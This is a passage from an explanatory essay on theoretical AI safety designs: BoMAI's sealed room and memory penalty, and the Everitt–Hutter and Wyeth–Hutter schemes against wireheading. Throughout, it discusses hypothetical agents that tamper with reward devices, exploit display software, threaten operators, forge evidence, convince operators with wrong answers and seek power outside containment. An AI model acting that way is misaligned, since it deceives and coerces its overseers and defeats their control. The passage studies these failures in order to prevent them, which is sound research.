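In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues consider the design well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

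But the walls don't determine what the agent believes. A program can compute each reward from what the computer's memory will contain after the operator has left, and it will fit every past reward as long as nobody has tampered with that memory. An agent that planned with this program would have a reason to get the memory changed from outside, even though the change would come after it had received the episode's rewards.

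### Charging for memory

BoMAI's environment programs run on a Turing machine with two work tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one. During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape but can't write any output.

The machine has to write the reward for one action before it reads the next. If that reward depends on what the operator will do outside next week, the machine has to compute next week's events during the episode, on the short tape. A program whose rewards don't depend on such events can wait until the episode is over to compute what happens outside, on the unlimited tape.

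The prior penalises long short tapes. In the 2019 version, each extra cell multiplies a program's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. The 2021 version is

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell})\;\propto\;\frac{1}{S_k^2\,N_{S_k}}\;\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S_k}$$

where S_k is the number of internal states of the k-th Turing machine and N_S is the number of machines with S states. The fraction gives less weight to machines with more states, much as the Solomonoff prior gives less weight to longer programs. The exponent of β is the program's space. It includes log₂ S_k because a machine could otherwise use its states as extra memory, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell. If β is 1/2, a cell costs as much as one bit of program length. If β is 1/1,024, it costs as much as ten.

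### Benign world-models

Cohen and colleagues call a program benign if its rewards match, for every sequence of actions, a feature of the world that doesn't causally depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in the same episode have influenced. A program that computes reward from the number the operator enters is benign, but one that computes it from the memory's contents next week is not.

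A program can be benign without being a task program. If the question-answering agent worked in the sealed room, a program would be benign whether its reward depended on the correct answer, the operator's belief, the key, or the reward cell as the computer reads it during the episode. An agent that planned with the reward-cell program might print the string that exploits the display software and writes a 1 into the cell, without any influence leaving the room.

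The prior does nothing to prevent this. Cohen and colleagues propose running the agent on a formally verified operating system, and their safety result assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. BoMAI is designed to remove the incentive to take power outside the room, but it may still prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can keep experimenting with an agent in the room that has no incentive to seek power outside it. One variant has two agents in the room argue against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

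The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

### Why a strong enough penalty works

Let μ be a perfectly accurate environment program. A program is ε-accurate if its probabilities for future events, given the history and the agent's policy, differ from μ's by at most ε. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate program that isn't benign uses more space than μ, with probability 1. The intuition is that an accurate program has to model the room, and modelling relevant events outside it takes extra memory.

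The proof has three steps:

1. Hutter's convergence theorem implies that the most probable program eventually becomes ε-accurate for the agent's policy and stays so.
2. Combine all programs that use more space than μ into one hypothesis. The probability that the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds c infinitely often is at most 1/c. A small enough β gives μ prior odds of more than c to 1 over the combined hypothesis. The probability that a program from this group leads infinitely often is then less than 1/c.
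3. Suppose that a program that isn't benign leads after this point. It is ε-accurate by step 1, so by the assumption it uses more space than μ. But step 2 says that such programs no longer lead, except with probability less than 1/c.

Since β can make c as large as the designers like,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the leading program is always benign}\big]=1$$

An agent that plans with a benign program has no reason to influence the outside world to raise its reward, so BoMAI is probably unambitious in the limit.

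The proof may need a very severe penalty. Suppose μ in the 2019 version has a weight of 2^(−1,000,000) before the memory penalty (an invented figure), and the designers want c to be about 1,000. The combined hypothesis includes simple machines with only one cell more than μ. To guarantee the odds against all of them, β must be about 2^(−1,000,010), so each extra cell lowers a machine's weight about as much as a million extra bits of program length. Most of those simple machines would soon make wrong predictions, so a milder penalty might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

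A penalty this severe would also slow learning. If an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, it starts about a billion bits behind. If the accurate model then saves 2 bits per step through better predictions, it takes 500 million steps to catch up.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the agent's behaviour in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The human mentor could teach it this in the episodes the mentor controls. The argument is plausible because the rule about the door is simple and the agent can observe its effects directly.

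The assumption itself is harder to judge. A program can save memory by making wrong predictions about actions the agent never takes, and still be ε-accurate for the agent's policy. If no real feature matches its rewards under every action sequence, it isn't benign, so the assumption requires it to use more space than μ. The intuition about modelling the outside world gives no reason to expect it to need that extra space.

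### Evidence from Gym agents

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems for reinforcement learning, as it stood in September 2019. For each environment, they considered the agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and selected the one with the smallest network. The width of its widest hidden layer stood for memory, and the number of dimensions of the environment's state stood for size. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels. Ten environments remained, including these eight:

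| Environment | State dimensions | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Network width generally rises with the number of dimensions, but it seems to depend on difficulty too. The two versions of BipedalWalker have the same number of dimensions, yet the successful agent for the harder one used a network four times as wide. The smallest network on a leaderboard may also be far larger than necessary, and an agent can score well without an accurate model of its environment.

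The assumption is about adding an outside world to a model of the room, so the closest test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues name this test as the next step but found no existing data for it. Their exercise is weak evidence for the assumption, and they present it only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

### Would a memory penalty favour the task elsewhere?

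A prior could also penalise memory use without the two phases or the sealed room. In the chess example, this would help the task hypothesis. Suppose the chess program needs 1,000 cells, the physical program needs a billion, and the prior penalises each cell by one bit. The physical program was already a million bits longer, and the penalty puts it about a billion bits behind. It saves 2 bits per step, so it overtakes the chess program after about 500 million steps instead of 500,000. The chess program's lead lasts about a thousand times longer but is still temporary.

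The effect is different if the agent's observations require a detailed model of the room. The mechanism program and the mixed program, which computes reward from the task, then both contain that model, so its memory cancels out, as does its length W. The remaining difference comes from the reward rules. The lengths below come from the earlier examples and, like the memory figures, are invented.

| Reward rule | Length | Extra memory | Total cost |
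|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reward cell | 50 bits | None | 50 bits |
| Refer to the operator's wishes | 400 bits | 1,000 cells | 1,400 bits |
| Use a full specification of good advice | 8,000 bits | 20,000 cells | 28,000 bits |
| Give a copy of the operator a library and a year | 150 bits | 1 billion cells | About 1 billion bits |

Reading a cell that the program already simulates takes almost no extra memory, while judging an answer takes some. The penalty is especially large for short definitions that require enormous computations, such as re-running evolution to find human values. The penalty would therefore probably favour the mechanism even more, unless the world model leaves out the inside of the computer.

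A memory penalty lowers the prior weight of programs that model anything they don't need for prediction. The dangerous mechanism is outside BoMAI's sealed room, and a program can predict accurately without modelling it. For an agent without a sealed room, the reward device is often easier to model than the task.

### Learning a utility function from reward

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter give a value reinforcement learner a prior C(u) over utility functions, which score each state of the world by how good it is. One of them is the operator's true utility function. The agent tries to maximise that function and uses its reward to work out which one it is. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's prior as favouring simple reward functions as well as simple environments, but those reward functions only have to produce the number that AIXI receives.

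The model covers one action and one reward. An action a leads to a state s with probability B(s | a). As in the delusion-box model, the reward device turns the operator's inner reward ř, here equal to u(s), into the observed reward r. The joint distribution is

$$P(u,s,\check r,r\mid a)=B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,[\,u(s)=\check r\,]\,B(r\mid s,\check r)$$

The third factor is 1 if u(s) equals ř and 0 otherwise. The fourth describes what the device does to the operator's number in state s. In AIXI, a single program covers both steps.

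If designers could specify the fourth factor, the agent could simply maximise the expected inner reward. But they would have to say how the device behaves in every state, including states in which the agent has altered it. Everitt and Hutter fear this is too hard in most settings, so their agent instead updates its beliefs about u as if the observed reward were the inner reward.

By itself, this leaves the agent behaving exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. After the agent observes a reward of r in state s, the only utility functions left are those that give s the value r, so expected utility equals expected reward.

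Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Both assign 0 to a neutral outcome. The true function, which the agent gives probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss. The other, which it gives probability 1/3, assigns 1 to a loss. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, its evidence will rule out the true function. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing and 0 from the neutral outcome, so it loses.

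### Making the two beliefs agree

The solution is to restrict the agent's actions. Let C(r | s) be the probability that the true utility of state s is r, and let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe a reward of r in that state. The designers have to ensure that the two agree whenever the device passes on the operator's number unchanged:

$$\text{device unaltered in }s\;\Rightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every }r$$

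The agent may then take an action only if the two probabilities are equal in every state that the action might lead to.

This rules out the rigged loss, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but assigns only 1/3 probability to the state being worth 1. An honest loss passes the test, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

Everitt and Hutter's theorem is that, for every permitted action,

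$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it. To see why, average the agent's later belief in u over the rewards it might observe:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u)\,\frac{[\,u(s)=r\,]}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r[\,u(s)=r\,]=C(u)$$

The first equality holds because B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel, and the second because u gives s exactly one value. The agent can't choose an action that it expects to shift its beliefs towards an easier goal. It can still learn from the reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking into a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make someone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

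With this design, neither the agent nor its designers need a list of actions that count as tampering, because the agent only compares two of its own probabilities. The theorem removes the incentive to tamper, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent never tampers. For example, if every utility function gives a state a value of 0, an action that also fixes the reward at 0 passes the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent rarely tampers by accident.

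They also tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four conditions of the reward device. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the device reported the maximum. The restricted agent chose only from permitted states, and under most settings the device was unaltered in all of them.

Before the run, the agent had to work out its prior over ten utility functions from its predictions about reward, using two states in which the designers knew the device was unaltered. This method needs at least as many such states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. If the prior covers every computable utility function, no finite number of states is enough.

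### The mechanism as a utility function

Everitt and Hutter suggest another way to get consistent beliefs, which is to use one Solomonoff prior over computable environments and another over computable utility functions. They say these "may turn out to be sufficiently consistent" but leave the question open. Exact agreement between two such priors seems unlikely, so the agent would have to accept an approximate one.

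A more serious problem is that a state of the world includes the reward device, so "the number in the reward cell" is also a utility function. An agent that maximised such a function would have reason to tamper with the device, and the function fits every reward the agent could observe, whether or not it has tampered. Everitt and Hutter, who discuss these functions in an appendix, hope that they have too little prior weight to matter.

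Under a Solomonoff prior, the weight of each utility function depends on the same description lengths as before. Suppose it takes 50 bits to refer to the cell and 500 bits to define good advice. The prior over utility functions then favours the cell by 2^450 to 1, so the mechanism hypothesis now enters through this prior instead of the prior over environments. The agent is almost certain that any state with a 1 in the cell is worth 1, and it also expects to observe a reward of 1 there. Because it assigns nearly the same probability to that value and that reward, the test permits tampering.

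Designers could allow only utility functions that ignore the device, but they would then have to say which part of the state is the device. To avoid this, Everitt and Hutter outline a utility function that scores every short stretch of the state's description by the same rule and adds up the scores. A device that takes up a small part of the description can then change only a small part of the total. This works if the description is laid out like the world and the operator cares about all parts of the world about equally. It might suit an agent whose goal is to have happy people in many places, but not one whose success depends on a single answer on one screen.

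The model also assumes that the inner reward always equals the true utility, which means the operator never makes mistakes. If a wrong answer convinces the operator, the agent gets false evidence without touching the device. To correct for this, the agent's prior would need assumptions about which of the operator's judgements are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the agent can't derive those assumptions from the operator's behaviour alone.

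### Utility functions that designers write

One could also remove the reward channel. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI to an agent that maximises a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. Part of their motivation is Cohen's argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference to utility.

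Such an agent doesn't have to infer what produces its reward, so the relative lengths of the task and mechanism programs no longer matter. The designers have to define the task themselves, however many bits that takes.

But a history contains only the agent's actions and the inputs it received. If the utility function rewards histories in which a camera shows a correct answer, the camera plays the same role as the reward cell, and the agent may gain by forging the picture. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by applying utility functions to states of the world. That is difficult to combine with AIXI, because its environment programs needn't represent the world in a common format that a utility function could take as input.

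Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide how to value histories that end early. Some hypotheses in a universal mixture stop making predictions at some point, and one interpretation is that the agent has died. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first step, 1/4 in the second and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3.

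They know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and think treating it as ignorance is equally natural. If the designers interpret it as death, they can choose what value to assign to a history ending. A very low value would deter the agent from testing the reward cell if enough of the prior's weight were on programs that stop after the test. It would equally deter harmless actions after which those programs stop.
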